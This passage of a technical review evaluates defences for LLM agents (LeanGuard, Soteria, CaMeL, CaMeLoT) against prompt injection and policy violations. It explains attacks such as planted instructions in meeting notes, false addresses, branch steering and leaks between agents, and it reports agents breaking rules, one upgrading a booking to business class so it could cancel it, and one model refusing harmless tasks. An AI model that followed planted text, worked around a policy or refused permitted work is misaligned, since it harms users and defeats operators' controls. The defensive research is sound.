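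The table shows the combined results for the five Qwen models with and without LeanGuard. The rates leave out episodes that the benchmark couldn't score, which were common in the medical and customer-service domains.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful direct attacks | Successful indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
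| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% | 27.6% → 0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0% | 55.0% → 0% | 4.6% → 0% |
| Files | 22.2% → 3.0% | no tasks | 5.3% → 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

In telecom, ordinary tasks rarely require the agent to change anything, while many attacks do, so a ban on writes separates the two very well. In travel, booking a flight for a customer requires the same kind of call that an attacker might want, so the ban stops both. The τ²-bench policies are much more permissive. For instance, they allow an exchange if the order has arrived and the customer has confirmed, so most customers entitled to an exchange can still get one.

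The reasons for the failures confirm that the policy, not the checker, caused nearly all of the loss. Agents failed 1,918 ordinary cases with LeanGuard that they had completed without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard refused to register a medical patient, so most later steps failed as well. In another 810, the first call it stopped was a write for which nobody had issued a grant or an approval. Only 103 cases, or about 5%, began with LeanGuard denying a call because it couldn't work out the call's effect or lacked other information.

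The read-only policy also accounts for much of the low rate of successful attacks. A database account without write access would have blocked many of the same calls without a proof. Nobody has yet run this test with grants for the writes that ordinary tasks need, so it isn't known how much of the protection would remain. Confirmation should help against indirect attacks, as it does in the exchange. It would help less against direct attacks, because the attacker is the user and can confirm the call. Most of the protection there would have to come from limits on whose records the agent may change and by how much.

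More detailed grants also wouldn't be enough for tools whose effects are hard to predict. Across the guarded DTap episodes, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects, and almost half of those calls were general shell commands.

### Attacks that need only a reply

Even under the read-only policy, 289 attacks succeeded. During these attacks, LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed anything, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details under a false pretext. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judges only by the agent's reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

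The medical results show the difference most clearly. LeanGuard stopped every direct attack aimed at ordering excessive or expensive tests, because ordering a test requires a tool call. But about a quarter of the direct attacks aimed at a false diagnosis or at treatment that ignored a patient's allergy still succeeded. A clinic using LeanGuard would need another way to check what its agent tells patients.

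## Soteria: plans proved to follow the rules before they run

LeanGuard gives agents a reason when it denies a call, but agents on τ²-bench later completed the denied action in less than a tenth of cases. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a model judge in *The Verifier Tax*. Their judge stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions on the original τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, agents succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never on the harder retail tasks.

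Sah and colleagues used two small open-weight models, so current agents would probably do better. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems with 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* says the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

An agent can also get stuck because of what it did before it was blocked. For example, it might cancel a customer's old booking and then learn that the rules forbid the new one. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer argued for formally verifying agents' workflows, partly because their tools can have irreversible effects. Soteria, by He and colleagues at Princeton and the software company Snowflake, does this by having the model write a plan and proving that the plan follows the rules before any tool runs.

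### A cancellation plan that skips a check

In the paper's main example, a customer asks to cancel booking RES123. The simplified policy has two rules. The agent must check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes its plan in a small Python-like language. The plan is a graph of states, joined by steps that usually call a tool. A step can have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far.

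| State | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetches the booking | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Works out the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | Nothing | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancels the booking | DONE |

This looks reasonable, but the agent never checks for flown flights. The formal version of that rule is

for every cancellation c, there is a check c′ of the same booking such that c′ ≺ c and c′ found no flown flights

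where ≺ means "happens before". Soteria translates the plan and the rule into Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier. The translation includes a log of the calls the plan would make, which exists only for the proof. At each end state, Dafny must prove that every cancellation in the log has a matching earlier check. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation and no check, so the proof fails.

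Soteria returns the failed rule to the model, which then revises the plan. The corrected plan has a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, after LOOKUP. The model gets up to eight retries, and since no tool has run yet, a bad plan uses up only some time and model calls.

Plans for longer requests are harder to get right, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has its own proof, and the model can use it in a larger plan like a single tool. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

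### Contracts, progress and compliance

The verifier computes what must be true at each state s of the plan, written Σ(s). For example, Σ(DO_CANCEL) includes the fact that the booking is at most 24 hours old. The verifier uses these facts to prove three properties.

- **Tool contracts.** Every call must meet the tool's precondition. A payment tool might require a positive amount, for instance. If the plan calls tool a with arguments v under guard g, the verifier must prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v), where P_a is the precondition.
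- **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. Some possible run must reach each state, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. A plan with one branch for "less than 24 hours" and another for "more than 24 hours" would fail at exactly 24.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must obey every rule. Some rules concern where a value came from, such as a refund amount that must come from the booking record, so the verifier also tracks which tool results went into each variable.

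The proof assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. Soteria checks each tool's result while the agent works. If the cancellation tool returns a booking that isn't cancelled, Soteria stops the agent, but the tool has already run by then.

These properties don't ensure that the plan does what the customer wants. All 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote have the form "for every call of this kind, …", so a plan that refuses every request obeys all of them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) try to check this as well in *CaMeLoT*, which also verifies plans in advance. A model describes what the user asked for by choosing from a fixed set of requirement types, such as "the plan must be able to reach a payment", and ordinary code turns the description into formulas. The model identified exactly the right set of required state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks.

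### When the agent leaves the plan

The proof covers the plan, but a model still chooses each call as the plan runs. Soteria shows the model a list of the plan's remaining steps, which gets shorter as results come in. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the branch that leads to cancellation.

The agent may depart from this list. If the customer also asks about booking RES456, the agent can look it up even though that step isn't in the plan. A monitor compares each proposed call with the rules and the calls so far, and it allows this lookup because no rule is broken. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing check. The agent can then use the list of remaining steps to continue.

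Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls the plan allows at its current state. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and would block the harmless lookup of RES456. He and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes work, but their experiments let agents depart from the plan.

Agents seem to use that freedom often. With verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 42%. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's violations probably came from leaving the plan, since nearly all of its plans passed verification in the sub-plan test. Some violations by either model may have come from plans that failed verification, because Soteria falls back on its best partly verified plan after the last retry. In this mode, the guarantee against forbidden calls therefore comes from the monitor, which is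 an ordinary gate.

### Duties to act later

One of the rules for file tasks says that after writing a file, the agent must read it back:

for every write c, there is a read c′ of the same file such that c ≺ c′

This rule differs from the one about flown flights mainly in the direction of ≺, but it is one of the rules that Ray proved a gate can't enforce without interfering with compliant agents.

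Soteria can check a plan against the rule because it rejects plans that loop back to an earlier state. Every path therefore ends, so "eventually" means "before the plan ends". The verifier checks the log at each end state and rejects the plan if any write lacks a later read. It could use the same method to check that every payment has a confirmation.

CaMeLoT's main example is an agent that handles security alerts. If it opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or escalate it to the response team:

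AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "sooner or later on every path". Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven variants, while a simplified checker that looked at one call at a time caught only one. The researchers chose rules whose violations such a checker would mostly miss, so the test doesn't show how often agents write plans like these. They also prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 in ways meant to produce bad plans. One of its plans left the ticket open for the day shift, and CaMeLoT rejected it.

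Some facts, such as whether a person will approve an action, are not known when the plan is checked. CaMeLoT's rule "Human approval before strong action" requires only that the plan request approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. The safe plan disconnects the computer right after the request, so unless the request tool itself waits for approval, the plan would disconnect the computer even if the person refused. A better plan would branch on the person's answer, as the cancellation plan branches on the age of the booking.

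A verified plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will perform a duty. The agent might write the file and stop, or the tool for reading files might fail. Soteria checks for unmet duties at the end of the task, which may be early enough to deal with an unread file but too late to undo a payment. In strict mode, Soteria blocks calls outside the plan and prompts the agent to continue until it reaches an end state, but it can't make the model propose the required call.

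### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench and on 43 Toolathlon tasks that involve the command line, file management and document editing. Toolathlon, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), is a set of 108 long tasks that use 32 applications and 604 tools. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

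The comparison included an agent with the policy only in its prompt and three guards. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, used a model as a judge. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked coded rules during the run. In the table, the best alternative is whichever of these four had the highest conformant success.

| Benchmark and model | No guard: completed | No guard: completed, no rule broken | Best alternative: completed, no rule broken | Soteria |
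|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
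| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria has only one column because its agents broke no coded rule, so its raw and conformant success are the same. Its conformant success was the highest in every row. In eight of the 12 rows, none of the three other guards did better than no guard, which fits the idea that blocking alone often leaves agents stuck.

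He and colleagues conclude that "safety and utility need not be traded off". The results on the airline and retail tasks support this, since even raw success was higher with Soteria than without a guard for all four models. But how strongly they support it depends on what counted as a violation and why success rose.

### What the count of violations leaves out

As with LeanGuard, the same rules define a violation and block it, so a count of zero is not surprising. The published rules are also looser than the policy in several places:

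- An airline customer with insurance may cancel for health or weather reasons. The coded rule checks for the insurance but not the reason.
- Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The coded rule accepts either amount in both cases.
- None of the 57 airline and retail rules requires the customer's confirmation before a change. LeanGuard's rules for the same benchmark do require it.

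He and colleagues also describe a run in which an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it could cancel it. The run received full credit on the benchmark, but they call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their own rules wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the cancellation would pass if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade and checked for flown flights.

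In other cases the rules require steps that aren't needed to get the right outcome. An unguarded agent might read the flight dates in the booking, correctly conclude that the customer hasn't flown, and cancel. That still counts as a violation, because the agent didn't call the tool that checks for flown flights. So without a guard, some of the gap between raw and conformant success may come from skipped steps that did no harm.

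Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark. He and colleagues later corrected some and added others while auditing the results. A company would sensibly fix wrong rules too, but because they adjusted theirs after seeing how agents did on the test tasks, new tasks might well reveal more mistakes.

### How much the proof contributes

To measure what each part of Soteria contributes, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell shows raw success, conformant success and the number of violations.

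| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 54% / 44% / 13 | 58% / 32% / 27 |
| With verification | 56% / 46% / 10 | 56% / 32% / 24 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 54% / 50% / 12 | 62% / 38% / 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% / 60% / 0 | 62% / 62% / 0 |

Verification alone raised conformant success by two points for one model and not at all for the other. The monitor raised it by 10 and 24 points. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much worse the agent would do if it had to recover from blocked actions without one.

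AgentSpec is the closest substitute, since it enforced a translation of the same rules without a plan. Its success rate was 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, but it was a weaker gate than Soteria's monitor because it let some violations through. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this model, planning may add little to a gate's success rate. The gap is much larger for Opus, at 88% against 56%, but each task was attempted only once, and nobody has tested the parts separately with that model.

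On the retail tasks, the plan seems to help Opus mainly by getting it to act. Without a guard, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required a change, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it made 11 lookups for an exchange, found everything it needed, and then transferred the customer. With Soteria, it completed the exchange. The agent is more useful because the plan provides its next step, which a plan without a proof could also do.

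More reasoning might have raised the retail score as much as Soteria did. In its system card for Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model completed an average of 91.9% of the retail tasks with no guard and at the highest reasoning effort. He et al. ran the model at low effort, where it completed 53.5% without a guard and 90.4% with Soteria. The two tests differ in other ways too, and Anthropic's figure measures only task success, so some of the successful runs may have broken a rule. Still, much of Soteria's gain on retail may come from compensating for low reasoning effort. A fairer comparison would give the unguarded agent a reasoning budget equal to Soteria's planning budget.

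Anthropic left out the airline tasks because it had reported policy loopholes in them that the benchmark's maintainers had not yet dealt with. Soteria's 88% on those tasks is therefore somewhat uncertain.

### Fewer finished tasks on Toolathlon

The claim that there is no trade-off is weakest on Toolathlon. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard and eight with Soteria. Haiku went from seven to four, GPT-5.4-mini stayed at five, and Gemini went from six to seven. Across the four models, raw success fell from 31 to 24 out of 172 attempts, while conformant success rose from nine to 24. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, some of these differences may be due to chance.

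Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the broken rules matter. Some of the 41 Toolathlon rules prevent serious damage, such as the ban on commands that delete whole folders. Others require careful habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it. He and colleagues found that skipped checks around file writes were the most common violations. In one run, Gemini fetched experiment results and wrote them to a file in two calls, breaking three rules. If the file was correct, its user might not care. A company that wants finished files would probably prefer the 13 tasks that Opus completed without a guard, unless some of the violations were dangerous.

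A company could reduce this loss by enforcing only the rules that prevent real damage and treating the rest as advice in the plan. He and colleagues did not test that.

### Cost per task

Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, so it costs more on customer-service tasks. The average airline task cost $0.80 with Opus, compared with $0.32 without a guard. With GPT-5.4-mini, the cost rose from about $0.03 to $0.12. Planning with Opus also added a median of 2.7 seconds per turn. The monitor's checks take almost no time because they only search the record of earlier calls.

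Each Toolathlon task is a single request that needs only one plan, and the average cost with Opus on these tasks fell from $0.97 to $0.43. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives the cost per completed task.

| Benchmark, with Opus | No guard, per completed task | No guard, per task completed with no rule broken | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.50 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.69 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
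| Toolathlon | $3.22 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

On Toolathlon, Soteria completes fewer tasks but costs less per completed task, even if violations are ignored. On the airline tasks, it costs more per completed task, whether or not violations are ignored. Many airline customers ask for the same few things, so a company could probably save money by reusing verified plans, which He and colleagues suggest as future work.

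## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data from steering the agent

Soteria's model writes its plan before any tool runs, but then reads the results as they come in and chooses each call itself. Text planted in a result can therefore still lead the model to make a harmful call that no rule forbids. In CaMeL, the model that writes the plan never sees tool results. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. They report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

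Losing seven points would be a modest sacrifice for a guarantee against prompt injection. Other researchers have since measured losses from about seven points to several times that. The loss depends a lot on the model and on whether the testers turned on the part of CaMeL that checks where data comes from.

### Sending Bob a document

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If someone had planted an instruction in the notes to forward other files to a stranger, an ordinary agent might obey it when it read them.

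CaMeL divides the work between two models, a design that Willison had proposed in 2023. The privileged model decides which tools to use, but it sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For this request, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
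title    = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here ask_reader calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no tools. It must return the kind of value the program specifies, such as an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and stores the answers in variables that the privileged model can name but not read.

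The planted instruction to forward other files now does nothing, because no line of the program forwards them and the quarantined model can't add one. But an attacker could write a false address for Bob in the notes. The quarantined model would extract it, and the program would send the document to the attacker. Willison's original design had this weakness.

CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so an email address taken from untrusted notes is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their labels. The policy for email might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. If it doesn't, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

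The labels don't show whether the address is correct, so the interpreter stops the email even if the notes are genuine and the address is Bob's. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on how often a task needs a detail that appears only in untrusted data, as with the NOMOS rules that limited an agent to recipients the user had named. With CaMeL, it also depends on whether someone is there to approve the call.

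### What an attacker can still change

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Second, every call has to pass any policies the company has written. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request, because the privileged model reads the request.

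An attacker can still influence which branch of the program runs. Suppose the program sends Bob a short message if the notes say he no longer needs the document, and otherwise sends him the document. Anyone who can edit the notes can choose which one he gets. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach, because the program contained both branches from the start.

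An attacker can also change what the agent writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can rewrite the schedule in the email, though it can't change the recipient or add a second email.

The harm can happen even when the agent does nothing unusual. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to book hotel A, whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for hotel B. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews in its answer, including the planted recommendation. That agent ran on a different system, but CaMeL would also let text from a review reach the user. If the user had asked which hotel was best, the planted recommendation could have changed the answer, and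 the user might then have booked the wrong hotel themselves.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and describes two leaks. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets the variable "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and the program can email a stranger that the customer is rich.

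The second leak is in the loop that retries a program after a failure. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and the labels don't cover the loop, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit. Both leaks are probably hard to exploit for someone who can only plant text in the agent's data, because that person doesn't write the program. Garby and colleagues have built an agent whose label tracking they proved correct in Lean, but two of 1,296 attacked runs still went wrong.

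### The 2025 results by setting

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reprints CaMeL's published results for two models, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of attacked cases, so the results probably measure how often the agent completed the user's task during an attack.

| Setting | o4-mini, high effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
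|---|---|---|
| Bank | 62.5% | 52.8% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 48.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 1.4% |
| Office | 81.4% | 53.8% |

Only one attack succeeded across the two models, and it was among the 144 run against o4-mini in the bank setting. Gemini's near-total failure on travel tasks can't be inherent to the design, since o4-mini completed almost three quarters of them.

CaMeL's published score with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 53.6% without attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.0% for GPT-4o with no defence, so the loss was about 29 points, not seven. On the median task with GPT-4o, CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

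Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent reads it. With GPT-4o, this stopped almost every attack, and the agent completed 74% of the tasks. On this benchmark, a filter with no guarantee was about as secure as CaMeL and considerably more useful. But the filter's security depends on the model that runs it, and with Llama 3.3 a few attacks got through. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

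### What the data policies cost

CaMeL loses the most usefulness when testers turn on the policies that check labels. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Each model completed 13 to 17 tasks with the policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. On the bank tasks, Garby and colleagues found that the policies roughly halved CaMeL's score, to 37.5%.

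Nikolaou and colleagues got similar results in September 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and its policies blocked at least 17 of the others even though nobody was attacking the agent. Another 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user had asked.

These tests probably overstate the loss of usefulness when a user is present to approve actions. The benchmark counts a blocked call as a failure, but a real user could confirm Bob's address and approve the email. The user would then have to check the address, though, and people do this less reliably once approval fatigue sets in.

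Switching the policies off avoids these blocks, but then the attack using the false address in the meeting notes succeeds again. AgentDojo is unlikely to reveal this because its planted instructions typically call for an extra action, such as sending a link to a colleague, which the fixed program prevents without any policy. A low attack rate on AgentDojo with the policies off is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't need them.

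### Measurements with 2026 models

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published tests of CaMeL with newer models and the policies off. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, all running CaMeL. One coordinating agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to the others. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack, and how often 949 attacks succeeded.

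| Model | Tasks completed: without CaMeL / with it | Successful attacks: without CaMeL / with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% / 84.4% | 1.5% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% | 36.1% / 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% | 24.6% / 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 13.4% | 2.1% / 0% |

The completion rates for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because Peters-Gill and colleagues left out those where the model refused a harmless request. They suspect it refused because it recognised the benchmark as a security test. On the 45 tasks, its completion rate fell by about seven points, or three tasks, which could be chance. With refusals counted as failures, the rate fell from 69.1% to 53.6%.

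Better models seem to lose less usefulness, presumably because they write better programs, but the pattern isn't reliable. On 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, while Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%.

The models whose scores drop least under CaMeL also appear to need it least. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so in this test CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is immune, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. A company that faces skilled attackers may still want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model, but AgentDojo can no longer measure how much protection that guarantee adds for the best models.

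CaMeL had poorer results in two other tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released version of CaMeL and found that it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The adaptation may account for some of the difference. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL on MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, which usually wrote programs that fetched the right data but stopped before doing what the user wanted, though those runs still count as secure.

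### Tasks the agent can't plan in advance

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the failures they saw came from fixing the program before seeing any data. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord has sent a notice. Please do what it asks." The landlord might want a higher rent payment, a signed form or a phone call about the boiler. An ordinary agent reads the notice and then decides what to do. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a branch for each possibility before the agent reads the notice, and the agent can't do anything the branches don't cover. The user is also asking the agent to take instructions from a document, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

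Smaller surprises also cause problems, because the code that extracts values from a tool's result is written before anyone has seen the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool, as the original CaMeL experiments had done. This only has to be done once per tool. Results that have the right format but answer a different question are harder to guard against. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued as normal.

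In one run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success, the user wanted feedback sent to Dora and Eve about their websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback into the program before any agent had visited the sites, complimenting Dora on her "clean design and user-friendly interface." Dora's page contained her email address, a planted instruction and one sentence about the page itself. The agent ignored the instruction but sent the compliments, which were not based on the page. A better program would have asked the quarantined model to write the feedback after reading the page, although the planted text could then have influenced what it wrote.

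Agents that operate a computer through its screen need especially long programs, because the program must cover every screen that each click might lead to. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model design to such agents. On 17 tasks, with five attempts at each, the planning model produced about three times as much output as all the calls to the quarantined model combined. The runs cost $5.40 in total, and adding a consistency check on what the agent saw raised this to $11.57.

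The agent could plan again after it has read new data. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a program can call the model again with new data, and the new program the model writes must obey the same restrictions as the old one. This lets the agent respond to surprises, but text planted in the data can influence the new program, so only the restrictions limit what that program can do.

### When agents pass text to one another

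CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both use CaMeL. In an attacked run of the same website task, the coordinating agent put the text of Dora's page into its message to the agent that handles Slack. The Slack agent treated that message as the user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction planted in the page and wrote a program that sent Alice a malicious link. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the October tests worked this way.

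Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction and data. The interpreter ensures that the instruction contains nothing that came from a tool. The data keeps its labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees it. No attack succeeded after that change, but GPT-5.5's score on ordinary tasks fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, while Fable 5's stayed at 84.4%.

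### Six ways to limit an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AgentDojo or CaMeL, think losses like these are unavoidable. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably guarantee protection against prompt injection, so they ask which agents can still be useful without handling arbitrary tasks. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

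| Design | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot links to the customer's last order |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | An assistant emails today's calendar to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a simple value | A model answers yes or no to whether a file is an invoice |
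| Dual model | One model uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | An assistant emails an address it has not seen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads any data | CaMeL |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | A car dealer's chatbot can't be talked into a discount |

The stricter designs need no labels or policies. If a planted instruction fools the model that looks for invoices, at worst one wrong file goes to the accounts department, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a fake invoice. A fixed list of actions takes almost no usefulness away from a shop's chatbot that only ever needs to do four things, but the same list would make a personal assistant nearly useless.

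CaMeL is the most flexible of the six designs because a program can combine tools in almost any way. That flexibility lets it attempt most of AgentDojo's tasks, but also means it needs policies to protect the values that the program passes around. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest choosing a design for each application and work through ten cases. For an agent that writes software, which has to read a lot of outside code and documentation, the dual model is the only one of the six they recommend.

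### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies as the program runs, so the agent might search the notes and fetch the document before CaMeL blocks the email. By then the model calls have already cost money, and in other tasks the agent may have changed something. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks for such problems before the first tool call.

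CaMeLoT translates the program into a graph of possible steps and gives each variable one of four labels: trusted, from the user, untrusted, or from the quarantined model. A variable computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels. CaMeLoT doesn't predict what the data will contain, so it treats both sides of every "if" as possible and assumes that a loop may stop after any number of rounds. A tool called a model checker then searches the graph for a path that breaks a rule.

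For the email to Bob, the checker would report a path on which the recipient comes from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT turns that path into a short explanation and prompts the privileged model for a new program. The new program might look Bob up in the company directory instead, if the company treats the directory as trusted. If Bob's address appears only in the notes, rewriting the program won't help, and the user has to approve the address or supply it.

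Some policies depend on facts that aren't available until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance and left the other six to CaMeL. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted when it can't determine whether the value is trustworthy. For example, a calendar entry that the user wrote is trustworthy, but CaMeLoT treats it as untrusted because it can't determine who wrote it.

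This caution causes some extra false blocks. In the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, both checks allowed 42 tasks that succeeded, and both blocked 17 others. Nine tasks succeeded only under CaMeLoT's check, mostly because CaMeL blocked them based on data that appeared while the program was running. Seven succeeded only under CaMeL's. If a company used CaMeLoT as intended, with CaMeL still running behind it, tasks would have to pass both checks, and the agent would complete 42 of the 97 tasks, compared with 49 under CaMeL alone.

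Nikolaou and colleagues switched off the rewriting of rejected programs for this test, except where a program used an operation CaMeLoT doesn't support. Rewriting might recover some of the lost tasks, but they didn't measure how many.

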